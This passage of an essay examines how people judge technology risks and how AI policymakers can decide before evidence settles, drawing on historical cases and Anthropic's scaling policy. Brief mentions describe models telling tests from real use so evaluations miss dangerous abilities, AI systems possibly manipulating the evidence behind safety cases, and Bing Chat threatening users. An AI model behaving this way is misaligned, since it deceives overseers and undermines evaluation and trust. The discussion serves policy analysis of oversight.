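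The second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks would change their view of its benefits, and vice versa. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. Individual answers were much less consistent than these averages. The rating that a text addressed moved in the intended direction half the time, and in 45% of those cases the other rating also moved as predicted. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in just under a quarter of all cases.

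Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not discuss.

| What the text said | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
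| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the prediction that a text describing a technology's benefits as low would raise its perceived risk, which had already failed for two of the three technologies in 2000.

It is less clear that feelings cause the pattern, because neither experiment measured whether the texts changed participants' feelings. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and so answer nearly the same question twice. They also cite a 2019 study that did not find the negative relationship.

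Evidence that a technology is useful can change people's opinion of its dangers even when it has no bearing on those dangers. This may have happened in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, where people who used ChatGPT for office tasks became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Getting useful help with an email provides little evidence about that danger.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

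In late 2006, over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Among those who knew more, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Some commentators inferred that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned more about it.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible harms, such as damage to the lungs. All then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant more benefit.

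The information made almost no difference to the overall average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But its effect varied with people's values, which Kahan and colleagues had also asked about. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept differences in rank and dislike restrictions on markets, averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. "Egalitarian communitarians", who tend to see commerce as a source of inequality, averaged 2.73 and 2.57. The gap between the groups was therefore 0.08 points without the information and 0.24 points in the opposite direction with it. Kahan and colleagues call people's tendency to fit their beliefs about a danger to their values "cultural cognition".

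They also offered a different explanation for why informed people liked nanotechnology. Individualistic people were probably both more inclined to read about new technology and less inclined to fear it. The informed people also worried less about mad cow disease and the internet, which knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly have caused.

The polarization was small and the estimate is imprecise. If each of the four combinations of values made up a quarter of the sample, and answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on the 0.32 estimate is about 0.33. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only shifts in the predicted direction, making significance easier to reach. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2008) reports a second experiment by the same team, which is weaker evidence than a replication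 by other researchers would be.

Tests by other researchers have given less support to related claims. Kahan later argued that people who are good with numbers polarize more, because they use their skill to defend their side. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that people's views shifted in the opposite direction from evidence they disliked.

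Those last results don't contradict the nanotechnology experiment. Its participants read good and bad news together, so each group could shift its view towards whichever it found more credible. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, people's views can diverge in this way without anyone being irrational. Kahan and colleagues also warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, though they did not think this inevitable. Twenty years later it has not become that divisive, perhaps because few people have had to take a side.

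### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) examines how people came to believe that nuclear missiles would hit their targets. It draws on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defense officials. Nobody could test the missiles under realistic conditions. For example, American test flights crossed the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic.

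MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people most confident in a technology are those at a middle distance from it, not those closest to it. The engineers who produced missile accuracy figures knew which assumptions they had made, and were often less sure of the figures than the officials who relied on them. Opponents of the missiles, such as politicians who preferred bombers, were also very unsure. The trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work.

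MacKenzie drew the chart as a sketch of the pattern and did not fit it to measurements. A university reading group objected in *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with politics. Barry Goldwater made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign. He was far from the engineering, but so were many politicians who trusted the missiles, so distance alone can't explain the doubts.

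A second challenge comes from climate science, where Lahsen observed and interviewed modelers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. Lahsen found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, since climate models come from many places. The modelers were also sometimes worse than users at noticing a model's flaws. Someone who has spent years building a model may have stopped questioning parts that a newcomer would check.

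Even where the trough exists, it describes how sure people are, not how accurate they are. An engineer can doubt a missile that works. A proper test would ask everyone to estimate the same quantity as a numerical range, record their loyalties separately from their closeness to the work, and check how often the ranges contained the true value.

### Forecasts that help to fulfill themselves

Sociologists of expectations study how beliefs about a technology change it, whereas the theories so far treat a technology as something people judge from outside. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product exists, because investors must keep paying for something that has not yet shown its value. Harro van Lente, a co-author of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), described the process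 as a cycle. Researchers promise a result, and funders who believe them provide money. The promise then becomes a requirement the researchers have to meet, and their work towards it makes the next promise more credible.

Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In a passage posted online in 2009, Disco and van der Meulen argue that chip-making techniques alone can't explain why the prediction held. Companies, laboratories and governments judged their progress against the law and aimed for the values it predicted.

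A forecast can have this effect when companies depend on each other. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* points out that chip innovation is spread over many organizations that can't fully see each other's work, so they need a common target. Imagine a chip maker and an equipment maker, each deciding whether to prepare the next generation in two years or three. A company that takes three years earns $6 million. One that takes two earns $10 million if its partner is also ready, and otherwise loses $4 million. If q is the probability that the partner will be ready in two years, hurrying pays when

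10q − 4(1 − q) > 6

which means when q is above 71%. A forecast that both companies believe can raise q above that level, and then both hurry and the forecast comes true. No forecast could do this for a chip that engineers were unable to build at any price.

Gordon Moore understood the value of coordination. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, reports that he and close associates promoted the law heavily because Intel relied on other companies for materials and equipment, and that they also set up the industry's technology roadmaps. According to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore later said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

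Mollick (2006) finds that the actual record of Moore's law does not fit its reputation as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, and many people quote 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives 1,024-fold growth, doubling every two years gives 32-fold, and doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold. A forecast that counts as correct at any of these rates is easy to fulfill. No one can observe the chip industry without Moore's law either, so any estimate of how much the law contributed to the industry's progress is guesswork.

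Many promises about new technologies fail even though people believe them. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, notes that early hype about new fields is often vastly out of proportion to the results. Belief can attract money and people, but whether that money and those people are enough depends on the technology.

AI forecasts can work in the same way, since investors who expect rapid progress pay for the computing power that makes it more likely. A correct forecast by a company leader is then weaker evidence of insight, because the forecast may have helped raise the money that produced the result. Pessimistic forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If investors expected a plateau and stopped buying chips, progress would slow even if the methods could still have improved a lot.

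### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes into *E. coli* from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Other scientists feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. They had no evidence that this would happen, and nobody had good evidence against it.

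In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments thought to be riskier. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later. No epidemic followed, and since 1982 diabetics have been able to use human insulin made by altered bacteria.

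James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. But the reassuring experience accumulated while the safeguards were in force. Some of the reassurance also came from discoveries made after 1974. In 1977, for instance, biologists found that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, which makes it unlikely that bacteria will produce a working animal protein by accident.

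Direct tests did not end the argument either. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that living bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus did not infect mice. Critics replied that some forms of the cloned DNA had caused infections when injected. The Asilomar meeting had also left out deliberate misuse, so a good record on accidents can't show whether people were right to worry about weapons.

### The year 2000 computer problem

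Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Unlike the danger from recombinant DNA, this fault was easy to demonstrate, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what failed. They could not easily test whether many small failures at once would spread through banks, power grids and supply chains. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70%.

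Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, on repairing computer systems affected by the Y2K bug. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some failures were serious for the people involved, such as a fault at a British laboratory that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down syndrome.

After so many repairs, both sides should have expected a quiet New Year. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause widespread disruption, and the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing it. A quiet New Year was then 90% likely if the danger was real and almost certain if it wasn't, so it should have lowered that person's estimate only to about 47%.

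Places that had done little are more informative. Italy and many small businesses started late and had few problems, and the economist John Quiggin has cited such cases as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because these places often relied less on old custom software, and they benefited when suppliers elsewhere fixed shared products. It supports the view that the last part of the spending achieved little, but not that all repairs were unnecessary.

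### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Opponents feared harm to health and wildlife, while developers promised higher yields and lower chemical use. Regulators had safety tests of particular crops but no long record of people eating them. The United States approved many varieties, while the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004.

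In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared patterns of disease in North America with those in Western Europe, a rough comparison group because people there ate far less genetically modified food, and found no sign of harm. It also found no clear evidence that the crops had made American yields grow faster. Weeds that had evolved resistance to the herbicide glyphosate had become a major problem, although scientists at Monsanto, which sold it, had argued in 1997 that such resistance was unlikely to become common. The evidence therefore went against the main fear about health and some of the reassurances.

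Even a single warning can be hard to grade, as the case of the monarch butterfly shows. In 1999 researchers at Cornell reported that 44% of caterpillars died within four days when they ate leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant corn. Field studies two years later found that caterpillars were rarely exposed to enough pollen to harm them, except from one uncommon variety that was already leaving the market. But farmers who grew crops modified to resist herbicide also killed much of the milkweed that the caterpillars eat when they sprayed their fields. Some ecologists consider this a major cause of the monarch's decline, and others dispute it. A warning in 1999 that modified crops would hurt monarchs may therefore have been correct, but because of the loss of milkweed rather than the pollen.

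Much of the dispute was also about who should control seeds and whether shoppers should be able to avoid modified food, and a finding that the food is safe to eat does not settle those questions.

### How far old cases can guide judgment of a new one

Three cases can't show how often alarms are justified, and a different three, such as asbestos, leaded gasoline and thalidomide, would have shown reassurance doing enormous damage. Longer lists also depend on judgment, because someone must decide what counts as a false alarm. In a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms. The science was still unsettled in many of the others, which a critic of precaution might have counted as false alarms.

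These cases help show which evidence to collect. People learned the most about the year 2000 problem by looking at places that had done little to prepare for it, and the best evidence on genetically modified food came from comparing two continents. Neither comparison would have been possible if everyone had taken the same precautions. Comparing companies or countries with different AI safeguards could provide similar evidence about harms that stay local, but not about a disaster that affects everyone at once, because there would be no unaffected group to compare against.

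Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Biologists could use the same weakened strain of *E. coli* for years, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next. A modified corn variety stays much the same from one harvest to the next. AI companies replace their best models within months, and a new model may have abilities that tests of the old one did not need to cover. A long record without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for recombinant DNA, and weaker still if progress accelerates.

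## Decisions taken before the evidence settles

The biologists who adopted safeguards for recombinant DNA and the companies that fixed the Y2K bug had to act before anyone knew how large the danger was. People making decisions about AI are in the same position, but with a technology that changes faster. They need a way to make choices based on uncertain beliefs about its future course.

### Acting too early or too late

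David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have designed suburbs that didn't depend on cars, but they had little reason to expect smog. Collingridge advised choosing policies and technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

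Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and these can become as hard to change as the technology itself. Waiting for conclusive evidence, however, may leave society unprotected.

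The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected soon went out of date. Drawing on research published before December 2025, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In February 2026, the month they published, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes. Waiting doesn't guarantee clearer evidence, though. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities, and that developers have reasons to keep important information private.

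### When acting early is worth the cost

Whether to act early depends on how likely each trajectory is and how much each mistake would cost. In a hypothetical case, a government can build a safeguard against AI-assisted cyberattacks now for $12 billion, or wait 13 months, when it will cost $4 billion because engineers will know what to build. If AI progress accelerates, attacks do $20 billion of damage with the early safeguard and $80 billion with the late one. If progress is slow, they do no serious damage either way.

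| Total cost | Acceleration | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early safeguard | $32 billion | $12 billion |
| Late safeguard | $84 billion | $4 billion |

Acting early wastes $8 billion if progress is slow and saves $52 billion if it accelerates. It has the lower expected cost when the probability of acceleration is above

threshold = waste if slow / (waste if slow + saving if fast) = 8 / (8 + 52) ≈ 13%

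A minister who gives acceleration a 20% chance and one who gives it 80% should therefore both build the safeguard now. Their disagreement would change the decision only if one of them put the chance below 13%.

If the safeguard prevented only half as much damage, the threshold would double to about 27%. If the government could cancel it once progress proved slow and recover half the money, the waste would fall to $2 billion and the threshold to less than 4%. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct.

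This method works badly for the largest dangers. If the damage were $1,000 trillion instead of $80 billion, and the early safeguard still prevented three-quarters of it, the threshold would be about 0.001%. People can't consistently estimate probabilities that small, as FRI's 2023 survey on extinction risk showed.

### How long to wait for evidence

The government could also wait for better evidence and then decide. Waiting for a conclusive answer saves the $8 billion that an early safeguard would waste if progress is slow. If progress accelerates, each month of delay costs another $4 billion, since the $52 billion builds up over 13 months. With p as the probability of acceleration, the longest worthwhile wait in months is

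longest wait = 8(1 − p) / 4p

A minister who gives acceleration a 15% chance should wait up to 11 months for conclusive evidence. The limit is a little under five months at 30% and two months at 50%. Less reliable evidence is worth a shorter wait. If the evidence would wrongly point to slow progress in one out of five cases of acceleration, the limit at 30% falls to about two and a half months.

Trend data often arrive too late to inform a decision. Telling a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one takes about a year of new models, even under favorable assumptions. In this example, waiting a year is worthwhile only for people who give acceleration less than about a 14% chance. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Waiting that long would be worthwhile for people who give acceleration up to about a 44% chance, if the answer were conclusive, though METR's own answer left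 a wide range of possibilities. Governments can therefore gain a lot by arranging access for investigators in advance.

### How much evidence a rule should need

Politicians and researchers often disagree about this threshold without putting a number on it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to establish first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. These views reflect a reasonable worry about inventing numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from AGI are not meaningful, because nobody has past data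 to calibrate them. If they are right, a calculation like the one above only makes a guess look precise.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. There is also no record of a new kind of failure before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth. Even with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight, it would have had a 39% chance of completing nine.

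Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing bans, but consider it a reason to adopt disclosure rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each.

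They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 authors of Bommasani's article had industry ties it did not disclose. (The article later noted that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.)

A defender of high standards of evidence can accept much of this. Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and also called for incident reporting and monitoring. In 2025, a larger version of the group argued in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The tobacco industry's tactics show that a call for evidence can be insincere, but such calls can still be right, as they were when people feared that genetically modified food would cause disease. Disclosure rules can also fail, because a company that must document dangers may let its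 lawyers write the documents.

That reply is a good argument against early bans but a weak one against reporting rules. Such rules are a small burden if AI progress turns out to be slow, so even a small chance of acceleration can justify them. But they don't stop an attack, and they will achieve little if danger arrives before officials can act on the reports.

A stricter approach is to restrict AI until developers have shown it to be safe, as regulators do with new drugs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something close to this for the whole industry once AI can greatly accelerate research. Developers would have to make a strong argument that neither outsiders nor their own staff, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and also argue that the models were unlikely to cause one on their own. The company adds that AI systems may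 by then be doing much of the analysis behind these arguments, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. If nobody can rule that out, developers can't show that their models are safe, and the requirement amounts to a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks that nobody can predict in detail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as stronger critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content. If securing hospital networks costs $5 billion and prevents $6 billion of damage from ordinary criminals, it is worth doing however fast AI advances. But defenses adequate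 for slow progress may be far too weak if progress accelerates, and resilience helps little against a disaster that nobody survives.

### Anthropic's threshold

People with different forecasts can also agree on a trigger, a result that would bring stricter measures into force. Someone who expects a plateau can accept strict measures that apply only after a dramatic acceleration, because they don't expect those measures to take effect. Anthropic hoped for this kind of agreement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had planned to use evidence from crossing a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

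But a company can change its own triggers when they become a burden, so they give outsiders little assurance. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Even so, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

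Under the current policy, Anthropic would cross its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
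- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

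On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the documentation covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole.

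To observe a doubling in its pace of progress, Anthropic needs a reliable baseline and enough recent data to compare with it. Outside evaluators with access can check both, but they would detect the doubling late. If the pace doubled today and stayed there, an average over the past 12 months would take a year to show it, and by then the company would have made two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If the pace tripled, the average would reach double after six months, and the company would have made 18 months' worth of progress in that time. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

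Anthropic needs only a forecast to expect a doubling, so it can act sooner. But the policy doesn't specify how probable the doubling must be or how soon it must come. If the company gave a threefold speed-up a 45% chance and a 1.2-fold one a 55% chance, the average speed-up would be just over twofold, even though a doubling would be less likely than not. Outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

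The standard of evidence for the cause is even lower, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. That suits a threshold that leads to precautions, because the company can act before anyone has separated the effect of AI from that of hiring or computing power. Meeting that standard would be weak evidence that AI had caused the doubling.

An expectation is a reasonable basis for the measures Anthropic has promised. It plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for security threats, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test its models' alignment. These measures cost far less than a pause and would be useful even if the acceleration never came. A pause based on an expectation would be harder to defend, because outsiders would have to accept a very expensive decision without seeing the forecast behind it. Anthropic suggests it may add earlier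 thresholds that are easier to measure and that trigger less demanding steps. On December 2, the company still listed the July version of the policy as current.

### How beliefs change the trajectory

Expectations of rapid progress can help bring it about, much as Moore's law gave chip companies a common target. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company would sign such contracts only if it expected to grow very fast. The contracts also create the situation Collingridge described, because each new one makes a later slowdown more expensive.

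Expecting rapid progress can also make companies more afraid of falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core plan as building AI that improves itself, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A forecast that AI will soon build its own successors makes a race look more dangerous but also makes winning look more valuable. Two companies that believe this forecast may therefore speed up even though both want a slowdown.

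Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October leaders of several companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because China might gain an advantage, even though most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

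Trump's argument about China has the same form as the companies' argument about each other, since nobody wants to slow down alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. A leader risks little by calling for a slowdown that the government is unlikely to arrange, so these calls are weaker evidence of what companies believe than an expensive decision to delay a model would be.

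### Scoring forecasts that people act on

If warnings lead to a slowdown, accurate forecasters may look wrong. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, and in the same post they urged companies to pause. If companies pause and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecast will count as a miss on a simple scorecard.

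One remedy is to score such a forecast only if no slowdown occurs. Forecasters and their critics would then have to agree in advance on what counts as a slowdown, such as a law or an agreement between companies that halves the growth of computing power used for training. Otherwise a forecaster could blame a wrong forecast on any minor regulation.

Even with a clear definition, "assuming no slowdown" can mean either that no slowdown happens or that none is possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on course to reach the milestone in 2027. If it is, alarming results lead to a slowdown 60% of the time, and the slowdown prevents the milestone. If it isn't, a slowdown happens 10% of the time. Out of 100 such futures, 65 have no slowdown, and the milestone arrives in 20 of those. The chance of the milestone is therefore 31% given that no slowdown happens, but it would be 50% if slowdowns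 were impossible. The 50% figure describes where the technology is heading, but only the 31% figure can be tested against results, because the futures without a slowdown are mostly those in which AI progress gave less cause for alarm.

Forecasters can also try to allow for their own influence. In 1954 Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, showed that a published election forecast can still come true when voters react to it, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached if development doesn't slow down and no chance if it does, and the chance of a slowdown equals whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 80% would reduce the true chance to 16%, but a forecast of about 44% would be accurate. In practice, forecasters can't calculate the right figure this precisely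 because nobody knows how governments and companies will react.

Shorter-term forecasts largely avoid this problem because they can be checked before a slowdown could have much effect. People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could state how large a speed-up they expect METR to find at Anthropic in the spring. The result would test part of their reasoning even if companies later agreed to slow down.
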